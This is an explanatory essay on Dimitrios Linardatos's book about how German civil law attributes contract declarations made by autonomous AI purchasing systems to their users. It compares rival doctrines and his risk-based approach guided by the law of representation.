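# Dimitrios Linardatos on Attributing Declarations Made by Autonomous AI Systems in Contract Law

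## How German law forms a contract, and why autonomous software is a problem for it

Under German law, a contract comes about when two parties make matching declarations of intent (Willenserklärungen), usually an offer and an acceptance. A declaration of intent is a statement or act by which a person brings about a legal effect. The rules are in the *German Civil Code* (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), which dates from 1900 and is based on the assumption that a human being decides. Companies now also buy through software that places orders without a person checking each one. The lawyers Schreiber and Espildora Schaepe (2026) describe AI that monitors a company's stock, researches prices and triggers orders. Suppose such a system at a restaurant chain forecasts a rise in the price of olive oil and orders 4,000 litres from a supplier the chain has never used. Nobody at the chain sees the order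 before it goes out. The supplier ships the oil and asks for payment. The legal question is whose declaration the order was and whether the chain has to pay.

Dimitrios Linardatos takes up this question in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (2021), a book on autonomous and interconnected systems in civil law. It is his habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German scholars for a professorship, which the University of Mannheim accepted in the winter of 2020/21. The book covers the law up to March 2021, so it does not discuss the European Commission's draft AI Act, published that April. Linardatos has held a chair in civil law, digital law and business law at Saarland University since April 2023, according to the university's *Kurz-Vita*. The book won two prizes in 2021, from the Esche Schümann Commichau foundation and the German Foundation for Law and Informatics,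 according to the *Schriftenverzeichnis* of Linardatos (2025). It discusses contract formation in § 7, which takes up some eighty of its more than 600 pages. Much of the rest concerns liability and a possible artificial legal person, the "ePerson", that would bundle responsibility for autonomous systems.

### What makes a declaration

A declaration of intent has an outward side and an inner side. The outward side is whatever reaches the other party, such as a signature, a nod or a click. Its meaning depends on how the recipient may understand it, in good faith and in view of business custom. The Augsburg law professor Jörg Neuner, in *Was ist eine Willenserklärung?*, gives the example of a website with "free download" in bold type and a charge of 0.49 euros per minute in small print. A visitor who clicks "Yes, continue!" has not agreed to pay anything, because an honest operator could only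 take the click as a wish to keep using the free service.

German textbooks usually divide the inner side of a declaration into three elements. The will to act (Handlungswille) is the will to do anything at all. Someone who announces under hypnosis that he wants to sell his house lacks it, in an example from the lecture notes *Skriptum zum Zivilrecht I*. Awareness of declaring (Erklärungsbewusstsein) is the person's knowledge that their conduct has some legal significance. The intention to conclude the transaction (Geschäftswille) covers the particular deal, including its object, quantity and price. A buyer who types 100 but means 10 lacks this intention.

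The legal consequence depends on which element is missing. On the prevailing view, there is no declaration without a will to act. (Neuner would drop this element and ask whether the person was capable of controlling their conduct.) Without the intention to conclude this particular transaction, the declaration is still valid, and the person who made the mistake can only undo it afterwards through rescission (Anfechtung). The hard case is a person who acts deliberately but does not know that the act has legal significance.

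Law students learn that case as the Trier wine auction. In the version Universität Trier uses for teaching, a man at his first wine auction raises his hand to wave to an old acquaintance. Under the auction rules a raised hand is a bid, and the auctioneer awards him an expensive bottle. Opinion is divided on whether he has to pay. One camp compares him with someone who makes a declaration in jest, which is void under § 118 BGB. It argues that if someone who knowingly says what they do not mean is not bound, neither should someone be who did not know they were declaring anything. The other camp compares him with someone who misspeaks, and considers the bid valid until he rescinds it.

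The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, chose between these positions in *BGHZ 91, 324* (1984). A savings bank had written to a manufacturer of steel buildings that it had taken on a guarantee of 150,000 DM for one of the manufacturer's customers. The court assumed that the bank's staff only meant to report a guarantee they mistakenly believed already existed. The manufacturer took the letter as an offer and, when the customer failed to pay, sued the bank and won. The court reasoned that a person makes a declaration even without being aware of it if, with proper care, they could have recognised that others might take their conduct for one and could have prevented this.

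The judges also rejected the comparison with a joker, who wants no contract and expects the other side to notice. Treating the joker's declaration as void gives the joker what they want. Someone who makes a declaration without knowing it is closer to a person who says "buy" but means "sell", and deserves the same choice. They can rescind and pay for what the other side lost by trusting the declaration (its reliance loss), or keep a deal that may turn out to be worth having. The bank lost this choice by waiting too long. It learned of the misunderstanding on 21 September 1981, sent a bare denial three days later and explained its mistake only on 6 October.

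Neuner objects that the BGB does not provide for negligent declarations of intent. Carelessness can be a reason to pay damages, but it does not show that anyone took part in legal dealings of their own accord. He thinks the decisive point is whether the person wanted to take part in such dealings at all. Outside special fields such as securities, he finds it fair to hold people to a contract only if they were seeking the benefit of one. The choice between his approach and the court's determines whether a person waving at a friend has a contract to rescind. It also determines whether the relevant question for software is what the user could foresee, as the court's test implies, or the user's purpose in deploying the system.

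### Messengers and representatives

German law distinguishes two kinds of people who help others make contracts. A messenger (Bote) only delivers another person's finished declaration. A representative (Stellvertreter) makes their own declaration in another person's name, and it takes legal effect for that person. If a restaurant owner sends an apprentice to the wine merchant with the words "twelve bottles of the house Riesling, at nine euros", the apprentice is a messenger. If the owner says "get us something decent for the weekend, up to 200 euros", the apprentice has to choose the wine and is a representative.

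A five-year-old can be a messenger but not a representative. If a messenger garbles the order, the mistake is one of transmission, but if a representative picks the wrong wine by mistake, the legal outcome depends on what the representative was thinking. Neuner adds that an order garbled by a messenger still counts as the sender's declaration, because the sender chose to use a helper and must bear the risk. This argument applies whether or not the sender was careless.

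The following rules of the BGB, in simplified form, come up throughout the debate about software.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| § 119 | A person who misspoke, or was mistaken about what their declaration meant or about an essential characteristic of the person or thing concerned, may rescind if they would not have made the declaration with full knowledge and a sensible view of the matter. |
| § 120 | The same right exists if the person or facility used to transmit a declaration transmitted it incorrectly. |
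| § 122 | Whoever rescinds for such a mistake must compensate the other side's reliance loss, up to the value of the contract to that side, unless it knew or should have known of the ground for rescission. |
| § 164 | A declaration that a representative makes in another's name, and within their authority, takes effect directly for and against that other person. |
| § 165 | A representative's declaration is effective even if the representative has only limited legal capacity, as a sixteen-year-old does. |
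| § 166 | Where a mistake or someone's knowledge matters, the representative's state of mind generally counts, although a principal who gave specific instructions cannot hide behind the representative's ignorance. |
| § 179 | A person who concludes a contract in another's name without authority must in principle perform it or pay damages, as the counterparty chooses, if the other person refuses to approve it; if they did not know that they lacked authority, they owe only the reliance loss. |

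### From the vending machine to the learning system

Machines were used to form contracts long before AI, and the older ones cause little legal difficulty. The operator of a vending machine decides what it sells and at what price, and deliberately fills it and switches it on, knowing that these acts have legal significance. The operator knows everything about each sale except who will buy the chocolate bar and when. The intention to conclude a particular sale is therefore a little unspecific, because it extends to every customer who puts in a coin, but it covers the whole content of the sale.

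That intention is harder to find when a rule-based program places the order. Suppose the restaurant chain had installed a program that orders 200 litres of oil from its usual supplier, at list price, whenever stock falls below 50 litres. Each order is a computer declaration, meaning that a program generates it without a human decision in the individual case. The chain still fixed the content in advance, and anyone with the rule and the stock figures could work out every order. It is easy enough to see the program as carrying out a general decision that the chain made once. This becomes difficult when a figure is wrong, for example because a sensor reports a full tank as empty, and the program places an order that follows from the rule but that the chain never wanted.

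With a learning system, the user no longer determines the content of the declaration at all. The 4,000 litres, the new supplier and the price all came from a calculation that the chain did not prescribe and could not have predicted. The outward side of the declaration is complete, since the supplier received an order like any other. On the inner side, a will to act and an awareness of declaring can still be found in the chain's decision to put the system into service, knowing that it would place orders. But nobody at the chain intended to conclude this transaction, and the software is not a person whose intention could count.

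The BGB treats a declaration without that intention as valid but open to rescission. But § 119 presupposes someone who meant one thing and declared another, and here no human had anything in mind about this purchase to compare with the order. The 1984 test is also hard to apply, because it depends on what a careful person could have recognised and avoided. A careful user of a learning system can foresee that it will order something, but not what. Neuner's approach works better here, although he was not writing about software that learns. Unlike the man waving at the auction, a company that deploys a purchasing system wants to take part in legal dealings and benefit from them. That explains why the company should answer for the system's orders in general, but leaves open whether it must also answer for an order that makes no sense.

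The rules on helpers also do not apply without adjustment. A messenger carries a finished declaration, but none existed until the system worked out the order. A representative makes their own declaration, which on a traditional reading only a person can do. Even if the oil was a clever purchase, that does not help the supplier. Universität Heidelberg's *Konsens ohne Willen?* (2024), the abstract of a lecture on contracts in the age of AI, describes contract as traditionally the domain of human will, in which economic rationality and mathematical correctness are not guiding principles. German scholars have proposed several solutions, and Linardatos's is to allocate the risk, with the law of representation as the guide.

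### Automation and autonomy

All this assumes that an ordering program can be distinguished from a learning system. Linardatos discusses the distinction on pages 78 to 91 of his book, under the heading "Automatisierung und Autonomie". He reviews earlier definitions, examines determinism as a criterion and discusses critics of the very idea of machine autonomy before giving his own view. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input. The book's index places bidding robots, which typically raise a bid up to a limit set by the user, on the page about determinism, probably as an example of mere automation. It lists the abilities to learn, adapt, decide, cooperate and look ahead among the technical preconditions of autonomy. Judging from this outline, he distinguishes between a system that carries out what its user has decided and one that decides part of the matter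 itself.

Linardatos criticises what he calls the "pauschaler Werkzeuggedanke", the blanket idea that a machine is a tool. In the introduction he asks whether every machine, however independently of a human will it operates, must count as a new kind of tool or as a medium of human intentions, so that some person is responsible for everything it does. He prefaces the book with a parable from 1908 in which five philosophers wake after a hundred years, see an electric tram and argue about where the horse is. One of them imagines a horse. A passing schoolboy tells them to look for the force that moves the carriage, whatever produces it. Applied to contracts, the lesson would be that lawyers who call every system a tool are imagining a human decision behind each order because there used to be one.

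Calling software "autonomous" risks suggesting that it has a mind. Marietta Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, criticises proposals to give software agents partial legal capacity as neither necessary nor suitable, and heads part of her argument "false anthropomorphisation". Linardatos, unlike Auer, leaves room for an artificial legal person, but he expressly wants a functional analysis and sets aside attempts to transfer human concepts to machines. One can accept his criticism of the tool idea without believing that software wants anything, because it is enough that the user did not determine the order.

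The book predates the language-model agents of 2026, which take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps, using websites, e-mail and other software. In July 2025, iRights.Lab (2025) still wrote that AI agents could "at least theoretically" steer whole processes, which they now do in practice. The law has developed more slowly, and the collection *AI-Contracting* (2026) still describes the questions raised by contracts made using AI as new and unsolved.

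Determinism is a poor test for these agents. With its randomness switched off, a language model can return the same text for the same input, yet its user still can't predict what it will order. Conversely, a shop program that picks a free gift at random is not deterministic in the ordinary sense, but it needs no new legal theory. The ability to learn is also an awkward test, since many language models stop learning once training ends and then only draw on the text they are given. The abilities to decide, cooperate and look ahead fit much better, as does the comparison with human helpers. A manager who types "restock the kitchens for the holiday weekend and stay under 3,000 euros" sets the budget and the purpose but leaves the purchases open, as people do when they instruct a representative.

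The agent's role also varies from one task to the next. If it fills a basket and the manager reads the list and presses "buy", the manager has made an ordinary declaration and the agent was a tool. If the agent places the order itself, nobody at the company has decided what the order contains. In his chapter on liability, Linardatos distinguishes between a machine's capacity for autonomy and its autonomy at the relevant moment. The same distinction seems right for contracts, where the type of software matters less than whether a person had already decided on the order.

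## The rival explanations and Linardatos's objections to them

Linardatos first surveys how other German lawyers explain why a machine's declaration binds its user. One explanation is the law of representation, which he later builds on in his own answer. The table applies the others to the restaurant chain whose purchasing system ordered 4,000 litres of olive oil.

| Explanation | Basic idea | Legal basis | Result for the oil order |
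|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator principle | Whoever sets a machine going answers for what it declares. | The act of starting the machine | The chain has a contract because it switched the system on. |
| Fiction | The law acts as if the user had wanted the order. | No specific rule in the BGB | The chain has a contract, as if a manager had ordered the oil. |
| Roman slave | A machine without rights can conclude contracts for its owner, as a slave could. | A model from Roman law | The chain must pay if it put the system in charge of buying. |
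| Messenger | The machine only delivers the user's declaration. | The rules on messengers, including § 120 BGB | The chain ordered the oil and the system passed the order on. |
| Blank declaration | The user signs an empty form and the machine fills it in. | The rules on blank documents, by analogy | The chain must accept what the system filled in. |
| Objectified declaration | The order is the user's own declaration because the recipient may understand it that way. | §§ 133 and 157 BGB, on interpretation | The chain itself ordered the oil. |

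On each of these views the supplier normally gets a contract. The reason differs, and this matters in less ordinary cases, such as when a guest talks to someone else's voice assistant. Kleiner's dissertation, *Die elektronische Person* (2021), considers four grounds for holding someone to the appearance of a declaration: will, fault, causation and risk. Linardatos chooses risk. He discusses the first five explanations in the table as "unbalanced" and objects, among other things, to relying on causation, benefit or fault. His headings and index show what he objects to more clearly than why, so some of the reasoning below is inference.

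### Whoever starts the machine

The initiator principle (Veranlasserprinzip) suits simple machines best. Linardatos links it to the idea of the machine as a "reservoir" of declarations, which presumably means that the operator stocks it with declarations in advance and customers draw them out. A learning system contains no such stock, so supporters of the principle rely on the user's act of starting the system. Konertz and Schönhof (2020) report in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht* that the legal commentator Spindler and, in more general terms, Cornelius find the user's will to act in this act of starting it.

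Konertz and Schönhof disagree, because starting the system would then have to look like a declaration to an outsider. Switching on a refrigerator that can also order food would not normally look like one, since its main purpose is still to keep things cold. They allow for exceptions if the user has stored account details and configured the system for orders, or if the system plainly serves no purpose other than ordering. Even then, they think only users with special knowledge of such systems could have recognised that they were declaring anything. That may well include a restaurant chain with purchasing software, but not a family with a new refrigerator.

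They also see a tension with the rules for online shops. A product page is normally only an invitation to customers to make offers, which protects the shop from customers it cannot assess and from contracts it cannot fulfil. A buyer who is committed from the day it starts its software has no such protection. The system may choose a supplier the buyer would have refused, or order more than the buyer can afford.

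The principle is more convincing when the software only accepts or rejects offers. Suppose an online shop uses a learning system to check customers' creditworthiness and confirm their orders. Konertz and Schönhof argue that if the confirmations of a simple rule-based program are the shop's own declarations, the same should hold for a program with more complicated, trained rules. The shop wants to accept orders in general, and accepting the wrong customer is only a mistake about one transaction. But the argument fails once the system negotiates, because under § 150 BGB an acceptance with changes counts as a new offer, and the shop did not choose the content of that offer.

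Linardatos probably has a more basic problem in mind: too many people can be said to have caused a declaration. The voice assistants he mentions at this point illustrate this well. If a dinner guest speaks and the host's device places an order, the guest triggered it, the host installed the device and the manufacturer trained the speech recognition. Konertz and Schönhof distinguish such cases by what each person meant and could control, not by who caused the order. If the guest meant to buy something on the host's account, they treat the guest as a representative without authority. The host may owe damages for carelessness if the device obeys any voice, but not if it was supposed to respond only to the host's. If the guest only wanted the lights on, there is no declaration.

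The idea of benefit (Nutznießergedanke) attributes a machine's declarations to the person who profits from the machine. In his chapter on liability, Linardatos lists it among the unsuitable grounds for holding users liable. His index places the price mechanism one page after the benefit idea in the contract chapter, which suggests an economic argument. Users do not keep all the savings from automated purchasing, because competition leads them to pass some on to customers through lower prices. The supplier also saves on sales staff, so if benefit were the test, it would be hard to explain why only one side should bear the risk.

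A defender could reply that the benefit need not be exclusive. The benefit shows that the user entered the market voluntarily, which is close to Neuner's reason for holding people to their declarations. This is a good answer to a user who denies any involvement in the purchase, but it does not help divide a risk from which both sides profit.

### Fictions, slaves and messengers

Linardatos deals briefly with fictions, messengers and slaves together. A fiction treats as true something that everyone knows is false, in this case that the user decided on the order. He attributes a "fiction solution" in the neighbouring field of contractual liability to a scholar named Klingbeil. Linardatos's objection is probably the one a philosopher raises in the tram parable. The argument is that an imaginary decision by the chain's manager does not explain why the chain should pay, just as an imaginary horse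 cannot move anything.

But lawyers have used fictions with great success, and Linardatos himself gives a good example in his introduction. The nineteenth-century jurist Savigny believed that only human beings were naturally persons in law, but he still found a way to treat associations as persons. Critics read this as make-believe. Linardatos answers that Savigny knew associations existed and was assigning them a legal status. A fiction is therefore acceptable if it openly assigns a consequence for a stated reason. An invented decision by the user is objectionable because it takes the place of such a reason.

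The comparison with slaves comes from Roman law, under which a slave had no rights but could conclude contracts. The master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a business. Otherwise, he was as a rule liable only up to the value of the fund he let the slave manage. Software is similar in that it can deal on someone else's behalf without having rights. But a slave was a human being with intentions, which software lacks, and the BGB has no comparable status. The analogy is more useful for the narrower point that a legal system can let someone without rights conclude contracts for another person.

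The messenger view is weak because nobody had finished the declaration that the system supposedly delivered. It is more plausible when the user has already decided everything, as when someone tells a voice assistant to order ten light bulbs and the device only turns speech into text. Cornelius, Grapentin, and Specht and Herold reject the comparison with a messenger even here, because the software may choose between several possible meanings. Konertz and Schönhof think this goes too far. They treat a misheard order as a transmission error like any other, whether the software was defective or merely unpredictable, but they do not extend this to software that decides by itself what to buy.

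Konertz and Schönhof also give an example that shows how odd the category is. A buyer tells a messenger to offer 20 euros and then, each time the seller refuses, one euro more, up to 25. The messenger has no discretion, but the seller sees someone haggling. German courts distinguish messengers from representatives by how they appear to the other side, so this messenger counts as a representative. A program that follows the same instructions does not, although the seller sees the same thing. They think this may be an inconsistency in the law. The example also gives Linardatos some support for looking to the law of representation.

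### The blank declaration

A person who signs an incomplete document and lets someone else fill it in knowingly takes the risk that the other person will ignore their instructions. If that happens, the signer is generally still bound by the text towards a recipient who relied on it in good faith. The courts derive this from § 172 BGB, which protects people who trust a written authority. Köhler applied the idea to computers as early as 1982. Konertz and Schönhof also name Gitter and Roßnagel (2003), Sester and Nitschke (2004) and Grapentin as supporters. Grapentin sees no difference between a person and a machine filling in the form.

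This explanation has a clear advantage over the messenger view and the fictions, because nobody has to believe that the chain chose the 4,000 litres. The chain left the quantity, price and supplier open, and the system filled them in.

Konertz and Schönhof object that signing a paper form with gaps alerts people to what they are doing, whereas a person who starts an autonomous system gives out an endless number of blank forms without noticing. Citing Wiebe, they add that one would have to invent a general awareness on the user's part of making declarations. Kleiner considers two further difficulties: whether whoever fills in the form needs legal capacity, and whether they would be liable like an unauthorised representative.

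Linardatos discusses the blank declaration together with the fault principle, presumably because it seems fair to hold signers to a form that was abused if they were careless with it. Fault is a poor test for learning systems. The chain may have tested the software, set sensible limits and checked its orders every week, and still receive a tanker of olive oil. If the contract depended on fault, the supplier would get nothing whenever the user had been careful. Counting any use of a learning system as careless would avoid that result, but fault would then no longer distinguish careful users from careless ones.

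Supporters of the blank declaration theory can answer that they do not need fault. Someone who signs a blank form knowingly gives up control over its content, and so does a company that connects purchasing software to its accounts. The missing warning matters for a family with a refrigerator but much less for a restaurant chain, and a spending limit works like a maximum amount printed on the form. This answer is convincing, but it turns the blank declaration into a theory about risk that the user has knowingly taken on, with the signed form as only an illustration. Wiebe (2002) had already treated the electronic declaration directly as a question of attribution by the risk principle, almost two decades before Linardatos.

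### The objectified declaration

Konertz and Schönhof conclude from the failure of these explanations that, as long as the law requires a will, an offer generated by an autonomous system is usually not a declaration of intent, even if the user is happy with the purchase. A supplier who has delivered could reclaim the goods as an unjustified enrichment under § 812 BGB, but would have no claim to the contract price. They suggest that recipients could treat the system's order as an invitation to make an offer, which the user would then confirm. This would require the recipient to know that it is dealing with AI, and would bring back the human check that the chain bought the software to avoid.

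Supporters of the objectified declaration don't require a human decision behind the individual order. They ask how the recipient could understand it, and the oil supplier had to read it as the chain's own. The 1984 decision on the savings bank's letter gives this view some support, but it still required carelessness on the bank's part, which the objectified view does not.

Konertz and Schönhof do not think current law has taken that step, but they find the result sensible. If the law no longer required a will, the account details sent with an order would be enough to show whose declaration it was. They consider it fair for that person to bear the risk, because that person runs the system for this purpose. They cite Foerster and Sosnitza in agreement. Linardatos does not count this view among the unbalanced ones, and compares it at length with the law of representation.

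### Teubner's partial legal capacity

All these explanations treat the user as the only legal actor on their side of the contract. The Frankfurt legal theorist Gunther Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, proposes giving the software itself a limited legal status tailored to its role, rather than full personhood. For contracts, this status would consist only of the capacity to act as a representative.

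Teubner (2019) restates the argument more briefly in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*. When software makes decisions, people lose control over them, but liability still depends only on whether a person did something wrong. If nobody did, the injured party bears the loss. Teubner calls this a responsibility gap and expects it to grow as companies delegate more tasks. His clearest example concerns contract performance. A business that uses a human helper is liable for the helper's mistakes under § 278 BGB. If it uses software for the same job and can show that it made no mistake itself, the customer may get nothing.

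Teubner argues that the prevailing doctrine on contract formation hides the delegation of decisions to machines. Under that doctrine, the human principal alone made the declaration, even if neither the user nor the programmer could predict it. Teubner considers this an untenable fiction. He also finds it inconsistent to invoke human dignity against any legal status for software. If delegating decisions to machines violated the constitution, in his view, the state would have to prohibit it rather than allow it and pretend that nobody had delegated anything.

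In Teubner's model, the software makes its own declaration in the user's name. It doesn't need consciousness to do so, because the courts now judge awareness of making a declaration by objective standards, which a programmer could build in. Teubner regards software as autonomous if it has to choose between alternatives, must weigh several criteria to do so, and behaves in ways its programmer can correct but cannot predict or explain afterwards.

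Auer replied the same day that the proposal is unsuitable because an analogy requires a comparable case. A representative knowingly makes a declaration of their own, and software lacks that awareness. To infer the awareness from the need for the analogy is, she writes, the logic of Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. She adds that unauthorised representatives are held liable to deter people from exceeding their authority. The prospect of paying damages does not deter software, so it would be simpler to program it to stay within its limits.

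Auer also denies that the new status is necessary. Product liability applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, so the law can assign responsibility for complex processes without creating a new person. An uncompensated loss does not prove that there is a gap either, because damages are the exception in German law, and people bear many accidental losses themselves for good reasons. She expects courts and scholars to develop stricter duties of care and rules on the burden of proof, based on who controls which risk.

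Auer has the stronger argument on contract formation. If the user is bound directly, the supplier has a solvent debtor and there is no gap to fill. If Konertz and Schönhof are right that the declaration itself is missing, legal capacity does not supply it. They reach this conclusion themselves, and add that a lawmaker willing to drop the requirement of a will could attribute the order directly to the user. Teubner's point is stronger for damage caused during performance, where he has also continued to develop it. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, he and Beckers propose that the user should be liable as principal for a software agent's wrongful acts.

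Auer's confidence in programming seems less justified today. A bank can enforce a spending limit of 3,000 euros, but a language-model agent may misjudge what the user wants from an instruction such as "nothing extravagant". The agent's capacity to misjudge does not make it a legal person, but somebody has to bear the risk of its mistakes.

### The balance of opinion

The prevailing view in German scholarship has been that the declaration is the user's own. The clearest statement of this comes from an opponent, Teubner (2019). Konertz and Schönhof dissented in 2020, denying that most autonomous offers are declarations under current law. Kleiner dissented in 2021, concluding that current law cannot fully deal with autonomous systems and proposing an electronic person. Dornis continued the debate in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Vertragsschluss* (2023), and in 2026 the collection *AI-Contracting*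 still called the questions unsolved. The older majority view probably still leads, but it is not settled doctrine.

The case law gives it indirect support. Konertz and Schönhof report that German courts have treated automated replies to online orders as acceptances if the replies said the order would soon be carried out. In those cases, a person had written the reply in advance and decided when the computer should send it. A court ruling on the olive oil will not have those human decisions to rely on.

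## Attribution by risk, with the law of representation as the guide

To hold the restaurant chain to its olive oil order, a court needs a reason that does not depend on a human decision about the oil. Linardatos finds one in the allocation of risk and takes the details from the rules on representatives. The following rough outline of his argument is based on his headings and index, with some of the links inferred.

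1. Nobody at the chain decided on this order, so it is wrong to treat the system as a tool that carried out such a decision.
2. Starting a machine, profiting from it or being careless with it are poor grounds for attributing its declarations.
3. The order arose in the chain's sphere of risk, and the chain can find out more cheaply than the supplier what its system might do.
4. The order therefore counts as the chain's, whether or not anyone there was careless.
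5. This leaves details open, such as whose knowledge counts and which of several companies is the buyer.
6. The BGB already settles these details for people who let a representative deal for them.
7. Software lacks a will and assets of its own, but the user can be the contracting party without them.
8. Courts should therefore take the law of representation as their guide.

### The risk principle

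The risk principle (Risikoprinzip) attributes a declaration to the person in whose sphere of risk it arose, without requiring proof of carelessness. German law already does this when a messenger garbles an order. Linardatos also discusses the Trier wine auction, close to a passage indexed under the "two tracks" of the law of declarations. He presumably means that people are bound by what they wanted and also by some things they didn't want but are responsible for.

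The economic argument concerns information. The index lists information asymmetries and, one page later, the "cheapest information gatherer", the party who can obtain the relevant information at the lowest cost. The chain can test its system, look at past orders and have the software hold any order above 1,000 litres until a manager confirms it, which takes a few minutes a month. The supplier sees only the order, and would have to ring every customer about every delivery to learn whether a person made the decision to order. If the chain bears the risk, it has a reason to check its own system, and the supplier does not need to make those calls.

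This works well as a general rule, but the user does not always have the easiest access to information. A supplier who receives an order for 4,000 litres from a single café can check it with one phone call. The developer of a language model knows far more about its errors than any restaurant does. Linardatos could answer that the supplier has no dealings with the developer and needs to know who will pay. That is a good reason to make the user the contracting party and let the user seek recourse from the developer, but it rests on clarity in business rather than on access to information.

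The principle also needs a basis in the code. In *Digitale Wissensorganisation*, a dissertation on whose knowledge counts when companies use autonomous systems, Linke (2021) describes supporters of the risk principle such as Wiebe, Kianička and Nitschke as resigned. In Linke's view, they consider the existing law inadequate and simply go beyond it. Linke also counts Foerster among them, although Foerster thinks the result follows from the code. This criticism may explain why Linardatos ties the risk principle to §§ 164 ff. BGB, which lets him show that the legislature has already allocated a similar risk.

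### What a guiding model is

The rules on representation apply directly only if the software is a representative, and on the traditional reading only a person can be one. Specht and Herold, among others, consider the cases comparable and therefore apply the rules by analogy. According to Linke, Kainer and Förster think only the legislature could take this step. Teubner combines the analogy with partial legal capacity for the software.

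Linardatos instead writes of the "Leitbildfunktion" of the law of representation, its function as a guiding model. In his chapter on liability he openly applies § 278 BGB by analogy, so his use of a different word in the chapter on contracts is probably deliberate. On this reading, the order binds the chain because of the risk principle, and the rules on representation determine the terms. A judge can leave out a rule that makes no sense for software and still apply the others.

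The chain owes the price and the supplier owes the oil, just as if an employee had placed the order, and the software is not a party to the contract. Linke, who wrote before Linardatos's book appeared, calls the system a mere vehicle of attribution. The publisher's summary of Linardatos's book includes the question of whether it is time to grant legal capacity to electronic agents. On his account, an ordinary purchase does not require it. He separately discusses an artificial person in contract law for cases in which many linked systems create strong risks or the legislature wants a new legal subject for policy reasons.

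The tram parable, which G. Schwarz published in a journal of civil law, helps to explain this approach. Each philosopher in it finds a different way to keep horses in his explanation of how the tram moves. The second attributes the movement to horses that the tram company used to own or may own again. This resembles the attempt to trace the oil order back to the day the chain switched the system on. The third declares the company a living organism, with the management as its head and the staff as its hands and feet. The fifth accepts two kinds of carriage, one moved by horses and the other by a force. The schoolboy corrects even him by pointing out that a force also moves the horse-drawn carriage.

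Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, point out that the BGB has no "machine declaration" and suggest that a new legal category, the electronic person, could fill the gap. An alternative is to ask why a human representative's declaration binds the principal. If it does so because the principal chose to let someone else deal for them and must bear the risk of that choice, the same reason can apply to software.

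In his introduction, Linardatos describes legal definitions as agreed abbreviations, tools that must be tested again when reality changes. He rejects "Begriffsjurisprudenz", Jhering's name for a nineteenth-century method that derived legal results from concepts. He announces this approach for the artificial legal person, but it fits his treatment of contracts equally well. A critic could object that he too fits new technology into an old concept, since he models software on a human helper. But his argument doesn't depend on software resembling a person, only on the rules producing sensible results.

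### Comparison with the objectified declaration

Supporters of the objectified declaration reach the same result with fewer rules, so Linardatos has to show that the extra rules are useful. He argues that the law of representation covers the sender, the recipient and what each knew, that it identifies whose declaration it is, and that it is easier to apply consistently.

Purchasing systems also receive declarations. Suppose the supplier's software replies that it can deliver only 3,000 litres, and the chain's software accepts. The objectified view depends on how a recipient may understand a declaration, but here no human on either side has read anything. For human representatives, § 164 BGB covers both making and receiving declarations on someone else's behalf.

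A party's knowledge often matters too. Under § 442 BGB, a buyer who knows of a defect when concluding the contract has no rights based on that defect. Suppose the supplier's offer mentions that the oil stood in the sun for a month, and the chain's system processes this and orders anyway because the price is low. If an employee had placed the order, the employee's knowledge would count against the chain under § 166 BGB. The chain should not be better off because it replaced the employee with software. Linardatos's index lists an "equality thesis" (Gleichstellungsthese) at this point, which presumably makes that comparison.

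Linke also applies § 166 BGB by analogy to systems that conclude contracts, and reports that several German courts have attributed information to a company even though its computers had collected and processed it automatically. Denga's habilitation on attribution in private and company law, *Zurechnung* (2022), discusses § 166 BGB as a model for allocating risk, which fits well with Linardatos's combination of risk and representation.

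It is harder to say what a system knows. Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, as Linke summarises it, distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is visible in the system's output. Implicit knowledge consists of the reasons for that output, which exist only as connections inside a neural network. Hacker thinks that attributing implicit knowledge requires looking to the system itself. Konertz and Schönhof deny that autonomous systems have any, and Linke would not attribute it to a company whose system only helps a human decide.

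Linardatos discusses implicit knowledge and then, on the next page, "input-output testing", which could help with the spoiled oil. An expert would give the system the same offer with and without the sentence about the sun and compare the orders. If the orders differ, the sentence influenced the system, even if nobody can explain how. If they are the same, the result is less clear, because an employee who reads a warning and ignores it still knows about it.

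Defenders of the objectified view can reply that the order is the chain's own and still apply § 166 BGB to the question of knowledge. Linke sees an advantage in separating the two issues, because the rules on knowledge would then fit any theory of how the contract came about. He adds that lawyers have stressed since the BGB came into force that § 166 does not merely follow from the theory behind the rest of the law of representation. Linardatos's argument therefore shows that the law of representation conveniently covers both issues, but not that the objectified view has to do without § 166.

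His argument about identifying the right person is stronger. Suppose an IT company runs one purchasing system for three restaurant chains, and an order names one of them. A representative must act recognisably in another's name and with that person's authority. By this standard, the named chain is the buyer if it commissioned the service, and the IT company is not, although it started the software. An objectified reading normally gives the same answer, since the supplier will also take the named chain for the buyer. But if that chain never signed up for the service, the order looks just as genuine, and appearance alone would make the chain pay. To prevent this, supporters of the objectified view need a further test, whereas the law of representation already requires authority.

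Linardatos mentions a "flight booking case" in this part of the book, probably the Federal Court of Justice's 2012 decision about a customer who entered "not yet known" as the name of a second passenger. The court interpreted the entry as a human reader would have understood it, although the airline had processed the booking automatically. This is sensible, but it means imagining a recipient who was not there. The law of representation also has a gap, because a human representative who does not reveal that they are acting for someone else is personally liable on the contract, and software cannot be. If the order names nobody, a court has to fall back on the risk principle.

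Linardatos also considers his model easier to apply and more coherent. That is plausible where staff and software share the work. If the chain limits both its buyers and its purchasing system to 3,000 euros, a court can ask the same question about any order above the limit, rather than discussing authority for the buyers and appearance for the system. Linke similarly argues that his own rules on knowledge are easy to handle because they parallel those for human helpers. For a routine order, the objectified view is still simpler, because the supplier only has to produce the order. Its defenders can also point out that Linardatos must set aside parts of the law of representation before he can use it.

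### What software lacks as a representative

Linke lists Bauer, Cornelius, Spindler and several others who object that software cannot form a will and so cannot make its own declaration, as a representative must. Linardatos seems to answer that a "functional" will to act is enough, so it would suffice that the system itself chose the content of the order. Lawyers require representatives to make their own declaration partly to distinguish them from messengers, and in this respect a system that picks the supplier and the quantity is clearly like a representative.

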